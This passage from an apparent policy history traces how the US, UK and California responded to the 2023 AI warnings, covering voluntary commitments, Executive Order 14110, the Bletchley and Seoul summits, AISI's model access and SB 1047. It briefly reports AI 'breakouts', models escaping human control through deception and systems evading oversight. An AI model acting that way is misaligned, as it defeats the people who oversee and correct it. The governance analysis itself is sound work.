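On 21 July the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" new models, meaning attack them to find flaws, and to check in particular whether the models could help with weapons or hacking, or copy themselves. They would share information about dangers with each other and with governments, and guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). They also promised to reward people who reported flaws, develop a way to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on each major model, research bias and privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

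The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else already on the market, so a company could keep selling all its existing products without breaking those commitments. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the text did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), wrote that a company could face sanctions if the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer fraud, treated a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

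Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Officials changed the scope for these companies to models more powerful than each company's own best one. Apple signed in July 2024.

The administration never presented the promises as a substitute for law. The July text called them a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was coming. Self-regulation came before a stricter rule in this case, but the administration was already planning the rule, and there is no sign that the promises made it easier to write.

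Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how well the companies kept their word. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence on all 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on that measure.

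The scores are low partly because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published. Apart from public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some signatories also built few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them. The more serious problem is that the White House set up no system for monitoring the companies, so nobody can tell which of these things they would have done anyway.

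### The compulsory part of Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Almost all of it instructs federal agencies, but section 4.2 required frontier developers to report to the government.

An executive order cannot by itself place a duty on a private company, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry to make sure it can supply the national defence. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under that act.

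The duty covered any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a large, general model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Its examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated hacking, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation." A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

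As a stand-in for those capabilities, the order set three temporary compute thresholds, to last until the Commerce Department wrote better ones:

- A company had to report a model if training took more than 10^26 operations.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the line was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models are much smaller than chatbots, and a single line at 10^26 would have missed them.
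- Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster in one data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the weights, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done to fix the problems they found. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, the results had to include any tests on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

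The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) cited the reports as one of the order's achievements. In September, the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, proposed making the reporting routine. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of relevant work planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The bureau does not appear to have finalised the rule before Biden left office.

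The choice of statute affected how officials could justify the reports. In the proposed rule they argued that the defence industry was putting AI into aircraft, intelligence equipment and cyber defences and had to know that the models were reliable and secure. They listed misuse by foreign adversaries and terrorists last. Some Republicans and industry groups objected that Congress had never meant the act for this purpose. Relying on the act also limited what Biden could demand. The administration used it to gather information, and nothing in section 4.2 stopped a company from releasing a model that had done badly in its tests. The licensing Altman had asked for would have needed a new law.

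Otherwise the order was close to what Altman had described in May. It defined the models by capability and used computing power as the practical measure. Self-replication, which he had given the senators as an example of a dangerous capability, appears in both the July commitments and the order. These ideas may not have come from Altman, but they did not come from the Blueprint of 2022. The alarm therefore influenced the reporting duty more than any other part of the order.

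Biden's concern about AI had several sources, according to Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led much of the work. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and had learned how software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, which added to his worries. Reed's account is weak evidence that any particular letter influenced Biden.

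### The instructions to agencies

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) counts more than 100 tasks in the executive order, assigned to over 50 federal bodies and mostly carried out through existing laws and agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and managing the risks of generative AI. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Treasury had to report on AI and cybersecurity in banking. Other sections covered workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights.

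One instruction might have become a second duty on companies. The Commerce Department was to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a very large model on their machines. But providers would have had to comply only once the regulations were final.

The civil rights sections continued work that predated the alarm. The order cited the Blueprint and a February 2023 order on racial equity. The administration would quite possibly have issued something similar even if nobody had warned of extinction.

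### Congress: forums, a roadmap and no statute

At the May hearing, Durbin had warned that the Senate was designed to "slow things down," and it did. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework centred on an independent licensing body. It was the closest any senators came to Altman's proposal, but it did not become law.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, held nine closed AI Insight Forums between September and December with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Senators could hear from company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. The guests at the first forum included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Hawley stayed away, and objected to closing the doors and inviting the largest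 companies to advise on their own regulation.

The show of hands for "a role" committed nobody to any policy, and the four senators could not turn it into a bill. In May 2024 they published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research. It also asked Senate committees to work out when the government should require testing of frontier models before release. Campaigners for stricter rules complained that a year of listening had produced a spending plan instead.

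By then the companies had also become less keen on regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, notes that Altman went from asking for regulation to opposing a modest safety bill in about fifteen months. It also argues that the focus on existential risk brought the government closer to the industry, since most of the safety work that followed was voluntary and companies helped to lead it. This argument fits the commitments well but the reporting duty less well, because the duty was compulsory and came from the same concern about extreme risks.

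After Republicans won the presidency and the Senate in November 2024, Politico reported that Schumer's framework was "likely dead," according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Transformer also reported that Ted Cruz, a critic of AI regulation, would chair the Senate committee responsible for technology.

### The repeal and what survived it

The Republican Party's July 2024 election platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, where it was the 59th item in a list of revocations (US Code note, reproduced by CustomsMobile).

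Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). Trump's later order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), builds on it.

The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations aimed to speed up data centre construction, reduce regulation and promote exports of American AI. It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. But it also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and fund research into how models work and how to control them.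 Section 4.2 of Biden's executive order had addressed similar concerns, but the plan did not include the order's reporting requirement.

The US AI Safety Institute, which would do the testing, also survived. The Commerce Department had set it up within NIST just after Biden signed his order, and in August 2024 the institute reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. When the newsletter Transformer suggested that repealing the order would abolish the institute, readers pointed out that the order did not mention it by name. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the new center would not. It kept the job of evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, still by agreement with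 the companies.

The voluntary commitments also outlived the order, as Wang and colleagues note, since no one formally cancelled them.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Reporting duty in Order 14110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding? | No | Yes, through the Defense Production Act |
| Who was covered | 16 companies that chose to sign | Any developer or cluster owner above the compute lines |
| What they had to do | Test new models, protect weights, publish reports | Give the government plans, security measures and test results |
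| Enforcement | None, except possibly consumer protection law | Commerce Department; small fines or prison under the act |
| In force in December 2026? | Never withdrawn, but nobody monitors them | No; it lasted less than fifteen months |

### Backlash or a change of party

The case for a backlash starts with the Republican platform, which mentioned Biden's AI order but not most of the other orders Trump revoked. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, endorsed Trump the month the platform was adopted and gave Biden's AI policy as one of their reasons. They thought talk of catastrophe was an excuse for rules that only large companies could afford. Trump also revoked the whole order, when he could have dropped the civil rights sections and kept the reporting duty, which applied to only a handful of rich firms. No comparable order on frontier models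 followed until the alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026.

The evidence for ordinary turnover between administrations is stronger, though. Order 14148 revoked dozens of Biden's orders, on subjects from climate to immigration, and Trump would almost certainly have revoked an AI order that dealt only with discrimination. The platform's complaint about left-wing ideas fits the equity sections far better than the reports about biological weapons. Trump's advisers were also divided on frontier risk. Transformer described some as strongly against regulation and others, especially Musk, as worried enough to want the government to act. The administration kept the testing institute, which it would have had little reason to do if it were reacting against the warnings themselves.

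Washington's tone had also started to change under Biden. The AI Now Institute points to an October 2024 speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who had attended the May 2023 meeting with the chief executives. In the speech, he presented the government mainly as a supporter of American AI companies in their competition with China.

The election probably decided the order's fate, and opposition to AI regulation helps explain why Trump did not replace its reporting duty. Both would have mattered less if Congress had written the duty into law in 2023 or 2024, when senators of both parties said they wanted to go further. Repealing a statute would have taken a House majority and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate.

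## The Bletchley Park summit and Britain's promised AI law

Britain responded to the warnings of 2023 with an international summit and a public body that tests models. In 2024 the Labour Party promised a law for the most powerful models and won the election, but by early December 2026 ministers had not introduced one.

### From the white paper to the summit

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter. Ministers planned no new law or regulator. They asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, in their own fields. Nobody would have been responsible for general-purpose models themselves, and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had left the same gap.

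Sunak kept this plan, but his attention soon moved to the most capable models. On 24 May he met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, he announced during a visit to Washington that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

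In April, the MEPs working on the AI Act had called for a similar summit. Two technology investors, Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford, pressed the case from inside the British government. Hogarth, who had warned in the *Financial Times* in April about a race to "God-like AI", became chair of a new government taskforce on foundation models, and Clifford helped negotiate with other countries before the summit. Sunak also saw an opportunity for Britain. In June he told a London technology conference that he wanted the country to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

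A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society. He added that he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought such a disaster would never happen. He argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that the public should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". This is better evidence that warnings influenced policy than we have for Biden's executive order, because Sunak cited a specific warning when he explained his policy.

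In the same speech Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The Institute for Government, a think tank, attributed this to ministers' enthusiasm for AI's economic promise. According to IT Pro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*, Sunak also asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, while many firms wanted clearer rules. In August the House of Commons science committee had urged him to put a short AI bill in the next King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws. That speech, five days after the summit, contained no AI bill. Sunak took the warnings seriously but treated uncertainty about the dangers as a reason to study them before legislating.

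### What the summit produced

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the EU had agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, including Britain, the United States, China and India, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and promised to keep working together. The declaration placed no duty on any company or government. Its most unusual feature was China's signature, which meant that Beijing and Washington had endorsed the same description of the danger.

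China did not take part in the next day's agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The text neither required a company to hand over a particular model nor gave a government the right to delay a release if a test went badly.

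Ministers told the UK Parliament afterwards that they had also encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Anthropic had already published one in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in late October. The companies chose their own tests and limits. Ministers also commissioned a scientific report on the risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 warnings.

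The most lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, initially funded with £100 million. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until 2030, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute's job was to test advanced models, do research and share what it learned. It could not demand access to a model, fine a company or block a release, and its founding document stated that it was not a regulator.

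### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the large American companies, Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They promised more than companies had at Bletchley. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting thresholds at which a model's severe risks became intolerable and explaining how it would keep its models below them. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

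That last promise, taken literally, is more demanding than any duty in Biden's order. But each company set its own threshold, and the signatories appointed no one to check compliance. By the spring of 2025, about a dozen developers had published frameworks, but others, including Mistral, had not. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, coordinated a letter in which more than 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

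Donald Trump was back in office when France hosted the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. The French called it the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs and public benefit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance had warned against excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

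Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, or AISI. It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and leave out bias and free speech. Its tests for dangerous capabilities continued much as before, but the new name matched the Trump administration's priorities. The American testing institute also dropped "safety" from its name that June.

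India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration about spreading AI's benefits. The leading developers promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises are useful, but much weaker than the promise in Seoul to withhold a dangerous model.

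Technical cooperation on safety continued with less publicity. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), that AISI had become coordinator of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments launched it in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The summits' drift away from safety fits Kingdon's account of attention moving on before officials have finished a policy, although the change of government in Washington was probably enough to cause it.

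### Labour's promise and the delays

Conservative ministers had begun to accept the case for an AI law before they left office, writing in February 2024 that every country would eventually need one, once it understood the risks better. The same month, a House of Lords committee called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, even though its members thought "apocalyptic" fears were exaggerated, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee therefore supported the main demand of the people raising the alarm without sharing their prediction of extinction.

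Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs). The new government repeated the commitment in its first King's Speech but did not include a specific bill. Kyle said that Labour would make the companies' commitments mandatory, according to the campaign group ControlAI. In a reply to the Commons science committee, ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation, promised a consultation "shortly" and said they would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

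The consultation did not appear. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had intended to publish a short bill before Christmas requiring companies to give the institute their models for testing. The newspaper now expected no bill before the summer. Labour sources told it that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

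In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported a second delay, of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that also covered copyright, after musicians, writers and members of the House of Lords fought the government over the use of creative work to train AI. This tied a rule for a few developers to one of the most bitter disputes in AI policy. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had described a narrower bill, focused on the public-safety risks of frontier AI.

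In October 2026, more than two years after the election, Rough found that the government had still not introduced the promised law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers some related powers to make AI safety regulations, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them.

### The return of alarm in 2026

The July breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic reopened the question. Sandle reported for Reuters in August that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Andy Burnham's new Labour government, was open to regulation if circumstances changed. In September a spokesperson said ministers "should not assume" that existing rules would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week later Narayan (2026) wrote to a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions"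 under consideration.

That chair was the Labour MP Liam Byrne, who leads the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 13 October the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from the companies. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said that senior officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". The admission is unusually good evidence because it went against the officials' own side.

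Ministers already had one bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, on protecting essential services from cyberattack. On 12 October they announced that they would consider using it to make companies report serious AI incidents and near misses. They also wanted to protect hospitals and utilities from autonomous systems that evade human oversight. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government tabled an amendment.

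People disagreed about how far the clause went. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that ministers could inspect developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. Smith objected to giving ministers such a broad power with so little scrutiny. Even on Smith's reading, the clause itself would place no obligations on developers until ministers had written the detailed rules.

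Ministers had failed to produce an AI bill in two years, but they were able to add a clause to a cyber bill within three months of the July breakouts. The clause is still the closest Britain has come to a binding rule for frontier developers, and it supports Kingdon's point about proposals that are already waiting.

Byrne's cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, verify a company's safety claims, require incident reports or stop a release. It recommended filling these gaps and placing a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

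Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, which the short bill of 2024 would have imposed. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

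### The institute's access to models

Reynolds's argument depends on how well voluntary access works. In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that developers had not given the institute some of their models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley. Computer Weekly reported that this worried the Commons science committee, which urged the next government to be ready to legislate quickly. Access then improved. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, and OpenAI did the same with its o1 model in December. By August 2026, according to Sandle, the institute had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

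The AI Security Institute was most useful in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that other governments wanted to learn from its work. The columnist Olson (2026) argued in *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills* that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. Britain got access to the model through voluntary cooperation, while the European Commission, despite the EU's AI law, did not get Anthropic's agreement to share it until June.

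But a company can stop cooperating. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, cited reports that the institute would not get either company's next models.

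By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation again. The Cabinet Office said this followed work with the developers "and the US Government", which suggests that Washington had some say over what a British agency could examine. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister said in a parliamentary answer that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (*USA: Anthropic*, Reed and Elmore, 2026). That was true of some models, but he did not mention Mythos 5.1.

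Access to a model also gives the institute no control over its release. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to a transcript published by Westminster Brief. The example is a little unfair because the institute concentrates on security threats, but it could not have stopped the release even if it had found the problem. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises a July report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, that makes a similar criticism. The group praised AISI's technical ability and called for a separate regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release.

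### Expertise or a substitute for law

Supporters of the Bletchley approach can argue that a government must understand models before it can regulate them. AISI has given Britain experts who understand them, which few other countries have. The summit was probably also one of the foreign influences on the AI Act's list of systemic risks. But Britain has yet to pass a law that uses this expertise. Ministers expected to publish a short bill in 2024, and AISI's staff could have tested models under it, so a lack of expertise does not explain why the bill never appeared.

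Critics argue that voluntary testing took the place of law. Their argument fits Sunak's position well, because he created the institute while arguing against early regulation. It fits the delays of 2025 less well, because the reasons reported at the time were Trump, investment and copyright, and ministers would probably have given the same reasons without the institute.

By late 2026 the argument had become stronger. Constantin, citing the *Guardian*, reports that officials fear a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American models. Critics see the institute's dependence on the companies as the reason to legislate, but it has also become a reason for ministers not to.

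The fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain's rate was 7% even without a frontier AI law, and the EU's was only four percentage points higher despite the AI Act, strict privacy rules and other regulation. Companies might be more willing to leave Britain because it is a smaller market, but the major American developers still sell in the EU under stricter rules than any that British ministers have proposed.

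Measured by the yardstick, the British response scores close to zero as law. Nothing agreed at Bletchley or Seoul binds a developer. The promises cover most of the leading companies, and those made at Seoul include a serious duty to hold back dangerous models, but no agency can enforce them. The institute is still operating in December 2026, with more skill and influence than in 2023 but no more power over the companies. Britain is better equipped than it was under the white paper but still lacks the law Labour promised.

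Ministers now hope for another international agreement. Burnham has proposed four "guardrails" and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Byrne's committee wants a global convention on AI safety that year. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, a convention could bind governments, but it would need the agreement of the United States, which refused to sign even the non-binding statement in Paris.

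## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

California's legislature went further than Biden, whose reporting duty rested on an executive order, or Britain, whose promised bill never appeared. In August 2024 it passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have legally required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill grew more directly out of the warnings of 2023 than any measure in Europe, Britain or Washington, so its defeat is a good test of whether talk of extinction loses more support than it wins.

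### From the extinction statement to a bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of an AI safety law in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The *New York Times* traced the idea to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where Wiener listened to young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists. A blogger who supported the bill, writing at Astral Codex Ten, gives a second-hand account of a former girlfriend who explained AI risk to a state senator and later heard that he was thinking hard about how to help. In both accounts, people worried about AI persuaded a legislator face to face.

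Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped shape and promote it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that had published the extinction statement. Another was Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI. The third was Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with little interest in extinction risk. It wanted a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and the bill included one, called CalCompute.

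Legislative staff repeated the warnings in their own arguments for the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the first hearing on 2 April, reproduced the pause letter's demand for a moratorium and the full extinction statement, and listed the best-known signatories. In June, staff of the Assembly, the lower house, opened the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) with a new letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who feared a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The Assembly staff judged the bill a strong framework for oversight given that danger.

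Alarm's influence is therefore better documented here than in Brussels, Washington or London. Two other influences are also clear from the bill's text and Wiener's statements. He took the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the definition of a large computing cluster from Biden's order, and he argued that California had to act because Congress probably would not.

### The version of March 2024

The version that senators first debated, dated 20 March, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform about as well, regardless of cost. It required developers to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that they could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities. A model had such a capability if it could help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, help cause at least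 $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, do as much damage through acts that would be crimes if a human committed them, or pose a comparably severe threat.

A developer that could rule these out had to certify it under penalty of perjury, and could then skip most of the other duties. Staff expected that most developers of such models could not rule them out before training. Developers that could not had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, test the model after training, and keep it off the market if an unreasonable risk remained. They also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

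A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the certificates and issued guidance. The state attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations, and could have asked a court to order the model deleted. Cloud companies would have had to check who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model. Developers and cloud companies would also have had to publish uniform prices, a rule with no obvious connection to preventing catastrophe.

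A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the safety determination a catch-22, since a developer could not test a model it had not yet trained. Staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, and that a developer only had to consider whether it could make the determination. If it could not, it could still train the model under safeguards. The coalition's objection to the compute threshold was more persuasive. It argued that by "equating model size to risk" the bill was both too broad and too narrow, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. Newsom made much the same point six months later.

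### The concessions

Wiener and the Assembly rewrote the bill twice, in June and August. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with changes. On 15 August the committee passed a version that included many of them. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains the changes from the sponsors' side.

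| Date | Change | Who had wanted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 18 June | Only models with more than $100 million of training compute count | Probably start-ups, who feared the cost of complying |
| By 18 June | Developers need to be able to shut down only the copies they control | Open-source developers |
| 18 June | Developers can no longer escape the duties by certifying a model as safe; outside audits become compulsory from 2028 | The Assembly's privacy committee; the Future of Life Institute had asked for audits |
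| 15 August | The Frontier Model Division goes, and an existing state agency takes over its main tasks | Anthropic, and critics of a new bureaucracy |
| 15 August | Civil penalties apply only after actual harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| 15 August | The penalty of perjury goes | Anthropic, among others |
| 15 August | Developers owe "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" | Anthropic, and critics who said nobody could foresee every harm |
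| 15 August | Someone who adapts another company's model has no duties below $10 million of compute | Anthropic and open-source developers |
| 15 August | The rule on uniform prices goes | Anthropic, start-ups and larger companies |

Anthropic mainly argued against letting the state dictate safety plans in advance. AI safety was so new, the company wrote, that officials could easily require the wrong things. It preferred to let each company write its own plan and to hold the company liable if the plan fell short and a catastrophe followed. Anthropic accepted that developers owed the public some duty to prevent misuse because they can train an AI model to refuse, whereas a laptop manufacturer cannot prevent a terrorist's plot and would not be blamed for one.

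Legislators did not make all the changes the company requested. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, though the company had asked for 15 days. They also kept the customer checks for cloud companies, the broad whistleblower protections and the attorney general's right to seek an injunction before any harm had occurred.

Other changes made the bill stricter. The March version recommended outside audits only "as appropriate", while the final text required one every year from January 2026, two years earlier than the June draft would have. The August amendments also required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the regulator.

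### What the legislature passed

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered versions of those models retrained with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Only the legislature could have changed the dollar thresholds, except for inflation adjustments.

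Before training a model, a developer had to secure it, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt and publish a safety protocol describing how the developer would test for "critical harm". The definition of critical harm kept the March list of disasters almost unchanged and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained, which Biden's order had not done.

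The bill would have barred companies from stopping or punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, even about a model the bill did not cover. It would also have required companies to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

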